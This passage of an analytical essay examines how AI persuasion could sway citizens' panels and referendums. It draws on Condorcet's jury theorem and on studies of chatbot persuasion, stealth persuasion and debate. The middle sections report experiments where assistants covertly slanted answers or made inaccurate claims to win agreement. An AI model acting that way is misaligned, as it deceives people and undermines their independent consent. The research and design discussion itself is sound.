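Framing by humans also sways people. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90 percent survive it than if the surgeon says 10 percent die. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, and every briefing has to start with some point. It may therefore seem unfair to hold framing against AI.

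Every briefing has some slant, but that does not entitle its supplier to choose the slant that wins the most votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives a parallel case. A passenger travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door.

The county also needs to compare the AI's effect with that of human authors. Suppose two competent officials, working separately and honestly, wrote briefings that won 58 and 52 percent approval from similar groups. That six-point gap is roughly how much approval can vary with the choice of author, even without AI. If the supplier's AI won 59 percent, the county would have little reason to attribute the result to AI, but at 75 percent it would have good reason to investigate. This baseline helps show how much AI has added, but it does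 not lower the standard. A decision that changes with the choice of official also fails the fourth condition, and the county should fix that whether or not it uses AI.

AI may well be more persuasive than humans in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that it beat skilled people, which counts against McKenna's earlier doubt that AI would ever be much more persuasive than humans. But McKenna's main worry is about control, and it holds even if AI is only as persuasive as a human writer. Those who can afford to build persuasive AI can easily deploy it on a huge scale, so a few powerful actors could come to supply most of the arguments that people use.

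The way AI persuades also makes the second and third conditions harder to meet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that methods that put more information into a conversation made it more persuasive. A long series of factual claims looks like rational persuasion, and it is if the claims are true and relevant. But few panel members can check thirty claims in an evening, so the accuracy of what they hear depends mostly on whoever built and deployed the system.

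### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives a mathematical reason to think a large panel might correct such errors by itself. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

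If each member judges independently and is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three members is right about 65 percent of the time. Among 101 members, it is right about 98 percent of the time. The larger group is more accurate, even though its individual members are not, because their separate mistakes mostly cancel out.

The assumption that members err independently is the weak point. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot does not make errors independent, because people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake for the same reason. A companion paper, *Independent Opinions?* (2013), gives the example of doctors who judge whether a woman is pregnant from the same test, which has given a rare false negative. Most of the doctors will be wrong, and adding more who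 read the same result makes a wrong majority more likely.

The false test result is a common cause of the doctors' opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that members may be independent once their common causes are fixed, but some common causes are misleading, and members are then wrong more often than right. In their simplest model, members are right about easy problems with some probability above one half, and wrong about hard problems with that same probability. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sums up the more general result as "the group cannot beat the facts".

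Human-run courts have the same limit. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List write that jurors in arguably every courtroom case depend on one shared body of evidence. AI can extend this dependence across panels if many of them use briefings from the same model.

### How much one slanted briefing costs

To see the size of the effect, suppose a panel of 101 decides by simple majority. There is a 30 percent chance that the briefing is slanted, and a slanted briefing cuts each member's chance of being right from 60 to 45 percent. Members do not discuss the question, and their errors are independent once the briefing is fixed.

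The majority is right 97.9 percent of the time if the briefing is sound and 15.6 percent of the time if it is slanted. Its overall chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.979 + 0.3 × 0.156 = 0.732, or about 73 percent.

A larger panel does slightly worse. With 501 members the chance of being right is about 70 percent, and it stays close to that as more join, because a huge panel is almost always right when the briefing is sound and almost always wrong when it is slanted. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that larger panels can do worse even when most problems are easy, if members' chances of being right on easy and hard problems lie at different distances from one half. Here those chances are ten points above one half with a sound briefing and five points below with a slanted one. Small panels sometimes reach the right answer by luck despite a slanted briefing, but larger panels do so less often. In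 this example accuracy peaks at about a hundred members.

Now suppose two authors write separate briefings, each with an independent 30 percent chance of being slanted, and half the panel reads each (50 members read one and 51 the other). Both briefings are sound 49 percent of the time, exactly one is slanted 42 percent of the time, and both are slanted 9 percent of the time. When only one is slanted, members are right 52.5 percent of the time on average, which gives a correct majority about 69.5 percent of the time. The overall chance of a correct majority is 0.49 × 0.979 + 0.42 × 0.695 + 0.09 × 0.156 = 0.786, or about 79 percent. This chance approaches 91 percent as the panel grows, because a very large panel fails only when both briefings are slanted.

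| What members read | Correct majority, 101 members | Correct majority, very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| A briefing that is always sound | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| One briefing, 30% chance of slant | 73% | 70% |
| Two briefings, slanted independently | 79% | 91% |
| Two briefings, always slanted together | 73% | 70% |
| Two briefings, never slanted together | 81% | Nearly 100% |

The last two rows show that independence between the authors matters more than having two documents. When one briefing from an AI model is slanted, a second from the same model might nearly always be slanted too, and it would then add almost nothing. Authors who lean in opposite directions can do better than independent ones. This agrees with earlier work by Ladha. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises it, negative dependence between groups of voters can make the majority more accurate even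 when some voters are poorly informed.

The benefit of two briefings also depends on how strong the slant is. If a slanted briefing cut its readers' chance of being right to 35 percent, a misled half of the panel would usually outvote a soundly briefed half. A panel of 101 would then be right about 61 percent of the time with two independent briefings and 69 percent with one. Splitting the panel helps only if the sound half can outweigh the misled half, so a designer who fears a very strong slant should not just give each half a different briefing. Members might do better reading both, depending on how well they can tell which is slanted.

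A weak slant does far less harm. If each member were still right 55 percent of the time with such a slant, a panel of 101 with one briefing would be right about 94 percent of the time, and its accuracy would approach 100 percent as it grew. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, proves that, in general, shared causes cap majority accuracy exactly when they can push the whole group below chance.

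An observer who looks at the members one at a time could easily miss the problem. Over many briefings, each member in the original example is right 55.5 percent of the time, and Condorcet's formula would give a panel of 101 such members an 87 percent chance of being right. The actual chance is 73 percent. The correlation between whether one member is right and whether another is right is only about 0.02, but by the formula in *Odds Law*, it makes the vote share of 101 members vary as much as that of about 35 independent members.

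Members who consult several chatbots face the same difficulty. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 AI advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variable, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. Agreement among chatbots may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems, although the simulated advisers were synthetic and the results do not measure how correlated real chatbots are.

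Discussion would change all these numbers. It gives members more sources in common, which makes their errors more alike, but it usually also improves their judgement. In the county's panel, a member who had worked in a benefits office could have convinced her table that the briefing was slanted, or seven people who had all read it could have talked her out of a correct view.

The calculation also assumes that a slanted briefing makes members less accurate whatever the right answer is. But a sponsor's slant pushes members towards yes, so it would make them more accurate about good proposals and less accurate about bad ones. The 73 percent figure therefore applies best to proposals the panel should refuse. On those assumptions, the panel would wrongly approve about 27 percent of them, compared with 2 percent if every briefing were sound. The real figure could be higher, since a sponsor has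 more reason to slant the briefing when its proposal is bad.

### What the theorem leaves out

Condorcet's theorem concerns only the first purpose of requiring consent, which is better judgement, and it applies only to questions that have a correct answer. One such question is whether the software suspends more valid claims than officials do. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer to questions like whether faster payment for most families justifies a longer wait for a few.

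The theorem also does not account for the protection that a veto gives. *The Power of the Multitude* argues that the strongest case for democracy is that it helps prevent anyone from consolidating and abusing power, and that the long debate over whether crowds are wise has distracted people from this. On that view, a panel with mediocre judgement can still be worth having if the sponsor cannot control it. The first two conditions directly protect the panel's independence from the sponsor, but a second briefing does so only if the sponsor controls neither briefing's author.

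Accuracy also does not give a group the authority to consent for others. A committee of five software auditors might be right about the benefits system 99 percent of the time, far more often than the 101 residents, who might read a slanted briefing. The county would be wise to ask for the committee's advice, but the committee could not agree to the system on behalf of the residents whose payments the system might stop.

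## Estimating how far AI can move the people who decide

The worked example assumed how badly a slanted briefing would mislead its readers, but researchers have measured how far AI can shift people's views in conversation. Participants usually rate a policy, talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the policy again. A control group does something unrelated, such as chatting about a harmless topic, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the persuasion.

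Some studies report the average movement on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, and others the change in the share of people who support the policy, which is closer to a vote. If everyone moves from 20 to 30 on the scale, opinion has shifted by ten points but probably no vote has changed. To compare studies with different scales, researchers also use standard deviations, which express a shift relative to how much people's opinions normally differ.

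### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, report a sample of 76,977 UK adults. Each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A summary of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* gives 42,357 participants, so the larger figure may count some people more than once.

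Model size mattered only modestly. In relative terms, extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the best instruction, which told the model to rely on information, moved people 2.26 points more than a plain request to persuade. If that is the 27 percent gain, the plain request moved people by a little over 8 points. With the extra training, very small models that anyone can obtain became as persuasive as huge commercial ones, so a sponsor would not need a leading laboratory's help.

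The number of checkable claims in a model's answers accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasiveness. Across nearly half a million fact-checked claims, the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. A supplier that chose its assistant by how much approval it won could therefore end up with one of the less accurate versions, even if it never asked for false claims.

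Chen and colleagues compared AI models with campaign advertising and with one another in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and raised support by about 20 percentage points over a placebo. A video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. The video lasted a minute at most, whereas a typical chat had seven turns, so part of the gap may be because chat participants spent more time on the issue.

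The second experiment, in November 2025, covered tuition and the minimum wage and had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by about 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. Today's models may rank differently, but with a spread like this, two panels using assistants from different developers could end up several points apart. The instruction to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

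Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts report that conversation was significantly more persuasive than a fixed message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Argyle's team used older models, which may explain the difference. If their finding holds, a written briefing could have much of the same effect as a chatbot.

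### AI against skilled humans

People at consent checkpoints have always heard from skilled advocates, so it is useful to compare AI with them. The November 2026 version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals and then exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The typical conversation took 14 minutes.

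The human persuaders were experienced, and the debaters also had time and incentives to prepare. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a professional fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

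| Persuader | Average shift on the 0–100 scale, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The 43 debaters who tied with the restricted AI had come back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

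The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without that limit, it wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It also made the chats somewhat less enjoyable, so the drop in claims may not fully explain the result, but across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved.

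The number of *accurate* claims tracked it less well. Participants' suspicion that the other party had "lied or made things up" was nearly unrelated to the share of claims that were false, so a panel cannot count on its members to notice false claims. A panel could remove an AI assistant's advantage over a human advocate by slowing it down and shortening its answers, but the assistant would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

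The share of opponents who switched sides matters most for a vote. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of humans.

Among the people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading would help protect a referendum held long after the conversation, provided the chatbot did not raise the subject again, but not a panel that questions an assistant on Saturday and votes on Sunday.

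### The psychedelics ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on an actual ballot question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs. The chatbots changed opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts the rise in support among sceptics at nearly 15 points. These are points on a 0-to-100 scale, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, so they do not mean that 10 to 14 percent of voters changed sides.

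The same chatbots had much less effect on the US presidential race. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two towards Donald Trump. PsyPost suggests that AI may be especially powerful in local elections and single-issue campaigns, where people's loyalties are less fixed. That would be a problem for consent checkpoints on unfamiliar technology. But the chatbots moved candidate ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland, so the US race may have been unusually hard to influence.

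About a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained a month later. Much of the effect again depended on facts, and the chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Vargiu and Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A panel member who thinks an assistant is neutral has less reason to be on guard.

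### From opinions to actions

People who give assent have to act as well as hold an opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Chatting with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

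The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it.

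On a panel where every member votes, a sponsor has to win over opponents, so the experiments on opinion are the better guide. In a referendum, many supporters stay at home, and a campaign could gain as much by getting them to vote as by persuading opponents. AI could also help people force a vote, which the residents of Clarksville did with a few hundred signatures.

In the last of the experiments with expert humans, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small commitments, and nobody has shown that AI would be as effective with a juror who must decide whether someone goes to prison.

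### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All these studies paid people to discuss the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when the subject came up. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment.

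For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, each person in one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

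The stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical vote. The stealth persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, but the effect could easily be zero, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The overt conversation shifted it by 21 points, with a range of 17 to 25.

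Stealth failed partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to persuade. The researchers had chosen basic income because it touches on many everyday subjects, but after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen an argument about it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 percent of the group never saw an argument, and the assistant made one in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.

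The rarity of the argument only partly explains why the stealth effect was small. For people who did get the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the overt effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The remarks were also short, with about 54 words in sentences naming basic income in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

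People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. They also note that their instructions were deliberately restrained, and that training a model to persuade, which they did not do, might make it more effective.

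A side experiment in the same study is more worrying for designers of consent checkpoints. During the settling-in period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It presented social media more positively to a randomly chosen half and gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion and nearly half that of the overt conversation. The slant was similar to that in the stealth version, but here participants had been told what to discuss.

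### Hearing the other side

None of the experiments so far let participants hear from an opponent. AI safety research has tested a similar setup, because some researchers hope that people could supervise very capable AI by watching two systems argue and judging which is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was correct about half the time. In others, two AI advisers argued for opposite answers. The judges could question the advisers in both types of session.

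The share of correct judgements rose from 63 to 70 percent with two advisers and fell from 61 to 60 percent with one. The small change with one adviser is the average of two large, opposite effects, which can be calculated from the paper's session counts. Accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the lone adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. That fall is steeper than the one in the worked example, where members given a slanted briefing were right 45 percent of the time.

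With an opponent present, people therefore do worse than they would with one honest adviser, but they avoid most of the damage from a misleading one. The benefit was clearest among judges who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19. They gave up a correct answer in 9 percent of debate sessions, compared with 23 percent of sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptical judges, the two methods did not differ reliably.

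Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar result in 507 judgements about little-known science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of one AI model raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single advocate did not improve it.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Their best result with people came from weighted voting, in which judges decide separately and some votes count for more. This raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, although diverse panels reversed the pattern. This finding may come mainly from the paper's AI judges, but it is a reason not to assume that discussion will undo a slant.

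Both studies used questions with known answers and gave each side the same AI model. A residents' group with a free chatbot might be less persuasive than a supplier that has trained its own model to persuade. Even an equally persuasive opponent can only help people see which claims are true, but a panel also has to decide how much delay for some families is acceptable.

### Which result fits a panel

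None of these experiments tested a group with the power to refuse a real decision, so we can only infer how their results apply to such a group. The best starting point is how the AI reaches the group's members. The three results from Velez and colleagues match three situations in the county.

| Situation | Nearest result | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A member's own chatbot slips in slanted remarks during chats about other things | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point |
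| The official assistant, which members take to be neutral, slants its answers about the software | The assigned discussion of social media | 0.168, with 0.101 left after three weeks |
| The supplier's chatbot argues openly for approval | One overt conversation | 0.36, or about 21 percentage points |

The main finding about stealth persuasion depends on people rarely raising the subject, so it does not apply to the official assistant, which is the hardest case. Panel members have to consider the subject, and nearly every question they ask gives the assistant a chance to influence them. The commercial penalty for being caught being biased is also weaker, because panel members may have only the assistant the county supplies, while customers can switch to another chatbot.

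There is no vote figure for the social media result. Scaling it from the overt conversation gives about 10 points, and scaling it from the stealth result gives about 5. Both estimates are rough because they rely on results from a different issue, but 5 to 10 points is a reasonable first guess for the effect of a slanted assistant that nobody contradicts.

Some features of a panel should lower the true figure. Members may hear from the supplier's critics and from each other, and they know their decision will affect real people. A sponsor also needs the panel to approve, and in the basic income study the overt conversation moved people less when it argued for the policy (0.22 standard deviations) than when it argued against it (0.42). But Chen and colleagues found that their chatbots were more effective when arguing for a policy, so which side is more persuasive may depend on the issue.

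Other features should push the estimate up. Members might question the assistant over several days, on a subject they had no opinion about the week before. A sponsor's assistant would also push everyone towards yes, whereas in many of the experiments the chatbots pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, which would largely cancel out in a vote.

Panels also talk aloud, whereas the AI's advantage over experts came from how fast it typed. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with about 600 people and found that these conversations shifted opinions too. Moving from text to speech would therefore not remove the problem, though it might well reduce the AI's lead over a human speaker.

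People who study an issue ought to change their minds sometimes, so a large shift is not always a bad sign. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging such shifts against deliberative polls, in which a representative group gives its opinions before and after balanced briefings and discussion. It compares the changes that six AI models produce on 12 policy topics with those in earlier polls. A chatbot that moves people in the same direction as such a poll is probably informing them, at least in part. The test is less useful for a new proposal like the county's, on which nobody has yet held a deliberative poll.

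## Choosing who decides, by what majority, and what follows a refusal

A slanted assistant that moves opinion by 5 to 10 points may or may not reverse a decision, depending on who votes and how many must agree. Whoever writes the rule for a consent checkpoint chooses both, as well as what happens after a refusal and who runs the body. The invented county's rule requires only a majority vote of its panel, which leaves the sponsors free to decide much of the rest.

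### A panel or a referendum

Panel organisers can pay members for their time, bring in critics and limit what members read during sessions. A referendum gives every voter a say, but nobody can make voters study the question or guarantee that they hear both sides.

The sortition advocate Simon Threlkeld strongly prefers juries to referendums, and notes that nobody has proposed deciding criminal trials by popular vote. Under the plan in Dissident Voice's *Let Legislative Juries Decide Laws*, every law would have to pass a consent checkpoint, the informed consent of a jury, before taking effect. Each jury would have 800 to 1,000 members, paid to work full time on one proposal for days or weeks. Supporters and opponents would get equal time, and jurors would then decide by majority vote in a secret ballot. Voters in a referendum learn about measures in their spare time, and have little reason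 to learn more because one vote almost never changes the result. Wealthy groups can also pay for signatures and advertising that their opponents can't afford.

The plan also covers proposals that no group is willing or able to oppose. A judge or commissioner chosen by jury would appoint someone to argue against them, and that person would have enough money to hire assistants. The county's panel may need such a person, since few local groups could afford to test the supplier's claims.

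A larger panel is also more likely to decide as the whole county would. Suppose 55 percent of residents would approve the software if they all studied it. A random panel of 48 would still fail to produce a majority about 29 percent of the time, while a jury of 1,000 would fail less than once in a thousand. In *Juries, not referenda*, Threlkeld (2015) defended juries of 100 by arguing that 50 laws a year would involve 5,000 jurors, a sample accurate to within 1.5 points 19 times out of 20. But that margin applies to the year's decisions taken together, and the margin on any single law would be about 10 points.

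The later plan uses small juries only to screen proposals. Nine votes in favour from a jury of 12 would send a proposal to the full jury of 1,000, and nine against would end it. With any other result, the proposal would go to a jury of 100, where 40 percent support would send it on. If jurors vote independently, the first stage would reject about 4 percent of the proposals that 55 percent of the public would support, which may be acceptable because the process would be much cheaper.

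A panel can also inform a referendum without replacing it. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly selected residents spend a week or so studying a ballot measure with experts, and their findings appear in the voters' guide, as Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported. All voters still decide on the measure, and the people who studied it have no stake in promoting it. But the panel's findings reach only voters who open the guide, and those voters all rely on the same page.

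### Lafont's objection to deferring to a panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes giving citizens' panels binding power. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) describes the case for binding power as a combination of two claims, that members resemble the public and that discussion improves their judgement. Lafont argues that neither claim can support the other.

If panels deserve power because they judge well, it is unclear why their members should be a cross-section of citizens. A panel that included foreign specialists, or left out people likely to be biased, might judge better, and the same reasoning would count against letting the public vote in elections. Panels could also deserve power because they resemble the public, but they resemble it less once discussion changes members' minds, as the organisers hope it will.

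A resident who was not drawn for the panel also cannot assume she would have agreed with the majority. If 30 members approve the software and 18 refuse after the same briefing and discussion, she cannot know which group she would have joined. She could read the material to find out, but then she would be trusting her own judgement rather than the panel's.

Lafont would use panels to prompt wider debate. A minority could point to a panel as evidence that people adopt the minority's view once they are well informed. Lafont also thinks settled public opinion protects a country from manipulation better than a panel can. Lafont's example is Europe, where most people reject the death penalty so firmly that no campaign is likely to bring it back. But opinion takes years to settle, and most of the county's residents have never thought about benefits software.

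*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) replies that deference need not be blind if a chamber chosen by lot shares power with an elected one, because the public can examine each bill as it passes between them. Many consent checkpoints already work roughly like this. The county's elected leaders must want the software before the panel can approve it, so the panel cannot impose anything by itself. Its refusal binds everyone, but only to existing arrangements. Lafont's objection is therefore weaker against a panel with a veto than against one that writes laws. It still has some force, because a resident who wanted the software cannot overrule the panel.

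Some political scientists complain instead that enthusiasts for deliberation and sortition picture politics as disinterested reasoning among individuals. In their view, democracy depends more on lasting groups such as parties, unions and movements, which bargain repeatedly and accept defeats because they expect to win later. A panel of strangers that meets for a few weekends can't bargain this way. Doctors, scientists, patients and donor families in the United States took a decade to agree on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. They started far apart, but they kept having to deal with one another and reached a compromise most of them could accept.

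Advocates of juries can answer that organised groups would still have a role. *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* (2026) proposes that anyone could put forward a law and that people selected to argue each side would present their cases to temporary juries, which would vote and then dissolve. This keeps the groups' knowledge while denying them the final vote, but it does not reproduce the long bargaining. A dissolved jury also cannot check whether the sponsor kept its promises. If the county's panel approves the software on condition that an official reads each claim before payment stops, a claimants' organisation should have the right to sue when officials skip that step.

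### How large a majority

Suppose 100 members vote independently and a proposal needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. If each member has a 60 percent chance of voting yes, the average is 60 yes votes. The total typically varies by about five votes either way, so the proposal passes about 9 percent of the time. If a slanted assistant raises each member's chance of voting yes to 70 percent, the average rises above the threshold and the proposal passes about 78 percent of the time.

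If 12 members vote independently and must be unanimous, the chance of approval is the product of their individual chances of voting yes. Raising each member's chance from 80 to 90 percent raises the chance of approval from about 7 to 28 percent.

| Rule | Each member's chance of yes | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members, simple majority | 45%, rising to 55% | 13%, rising to 82% |
| 100 members, simple majority | 60%, rising to 70% | 97%, rising to nearly 100% |
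| 100 members, two-thirds | 60%, rising to 70% | 9%, rising to 78% |
| 12 members, unanimous | 80%, rising to 90% | 7%, rising to 28% |

A higher threshold changes which proposals are sensitive to slant, but it does not make a large panel less sensitive. Under a simple majority, slant matters most when about half the members would vote yes without it, and under a two-thirds rule it matters most when somewhat fewer than two-thirds would.

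A designer who expects a ten-point slant might try to cancel it by requiring 60 votes out of 100. A proposal with 45 percent support, pushed up to 55 by the slant, would then pass 18 percent of the time, close to the 13 percent expected with an honest briefing and a simple majority. But the higher threshold would also penalise honest sponsors. A proposal with 55 percent support after an honest briefing would pass only 18 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent under a simple majority.

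The majority required should therefore depend mainly on whom the rule is meant to protect. A simple majority gives supporters and opponents equal weight, which suits a decision that affects everyone similarly and is easy to reverse. A two-thirds majority protects people who would lose from a change that only a narrow majority wants. Unanimity suits cases where a mistake would be terrible for one person, such as a criminal conviction, because a single juror who notices the mistake can stop it. But unanimity also lets one stubborn or bribed member block a good proposal. In practice, unanimous juries agree far more often than multiplying each juror's separate chance of agreeing would suggest, because jurors discuss the case and the last few often give way.

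Like Condorcet's theorem, these calculations assume that members err independently. Suppose instead that the briefing is slanted half the time, and each of the 100 members has a 70 percent chance of voting yes after a slanted briefing and a 50 percent chance after a sound one. The average is still 60 percent, but the chance of reaching two-thirds rises from 9 to 39 percent. Unanimous approval by the 12-member panel likewise becomes about twice as likely if all its members have a 90 percent chance of voting yes half the time and a 70 percent chance the other half, rather than always 80 percent. A shared slant moves many members at once, so it can produce the large majorities that people take as a sign of broad agreement. A supermajority rule guards well against a narrow win by chance but poorly against an error that members share, for which a rival briefing is a better remedy.

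Requiring a second majority can protect a group that would otherwise always lose. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, accepts that federal states may require both a majority of voters and a majority in a set number of regions. The county could require a majority of the whole panel and a majority of the members who claim housing benefit. The supplier would then have to persuade most of the members whose payments its software might stop.

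A high threshold can also protect those who already hold power, because it mostly restrains citizens when they write the proposals. In November 2026, South Dakota voters rejected a rule requiring 60 percent support for constitutional amendments (Winger, 2026, *South Dakota Voters Defeat Ballot Measure*). North Dakota voters rejected a similar rule by about 56 to 44 percent (KFGO, 2026, *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota's constitution*). In Bolts' *Disrespectful for Voters*, the South Dakota campaigner Rick Weiland argued that Republicans, who held 97 of the legislature's 105 seats, wanted the change because citizens could get around them by initiative.

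### When silence or deadlock counts as an answer

A panel may never give a clear answer, because its members split evenly, too few attend, or the county puts off convening it. Where the sponsor controls the money or the timetable, the safer default is to count all of these as a no. The sponsor then has a reason to fund the panel properly and help it finish. Counting them as a yes would let the sponsor win by underfunding the panel or sending it 3,000 pages the day before the deadline.

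Counting silence as a yes makes more sense when there are too many decisions to vote on. In 23 US states, citizens can petition for a public vote on a law the legislature has passed, and the law stands if nobody petitions against it. Voters repealed 344 (65 percent) of the 530 laws that reached such a vote, according to Ballotpedia's *List of veto referendums*. This does not show that most laws are unpopular, because opponents rarely collect signatures against a law they expect voters to keep. The system saves voters' attention for disputed laws, but it works only if someone notices the law in time and can afford a petition, and AI could help with both.

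Counting absence as a no can also reward opponents for staying at home. Suppose a referendum is valid only if half the electorate votes. The Venice Commission gives the example of a proposal that 48 percent of electors support and 5 percent oppose, while the rest plan to abstain. If the 5 percent vote, the proposal passes, but if they stay at home, turnout falls below half and it fails. The Commission advises against minimum turnouts for this reason.

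Absence is a smaller problem for panels because organisers can replace absent members, but attendance still matters. A US federal grand jury needs 12 votes to indict, however many jurors attend. That is 52 percent of those present when all 23 attend and 75 percent when only 16 do, so full attendance helps the prosecutor.

A deadlock should also count as a refusal when the sponsor wants to try again. In US criminal trials, the prosecutor can usually retry a defendant if the jury cannot agree. If the county followed that practice, the supplier could demand a new panel after every deadlock.

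### Asking again after a no

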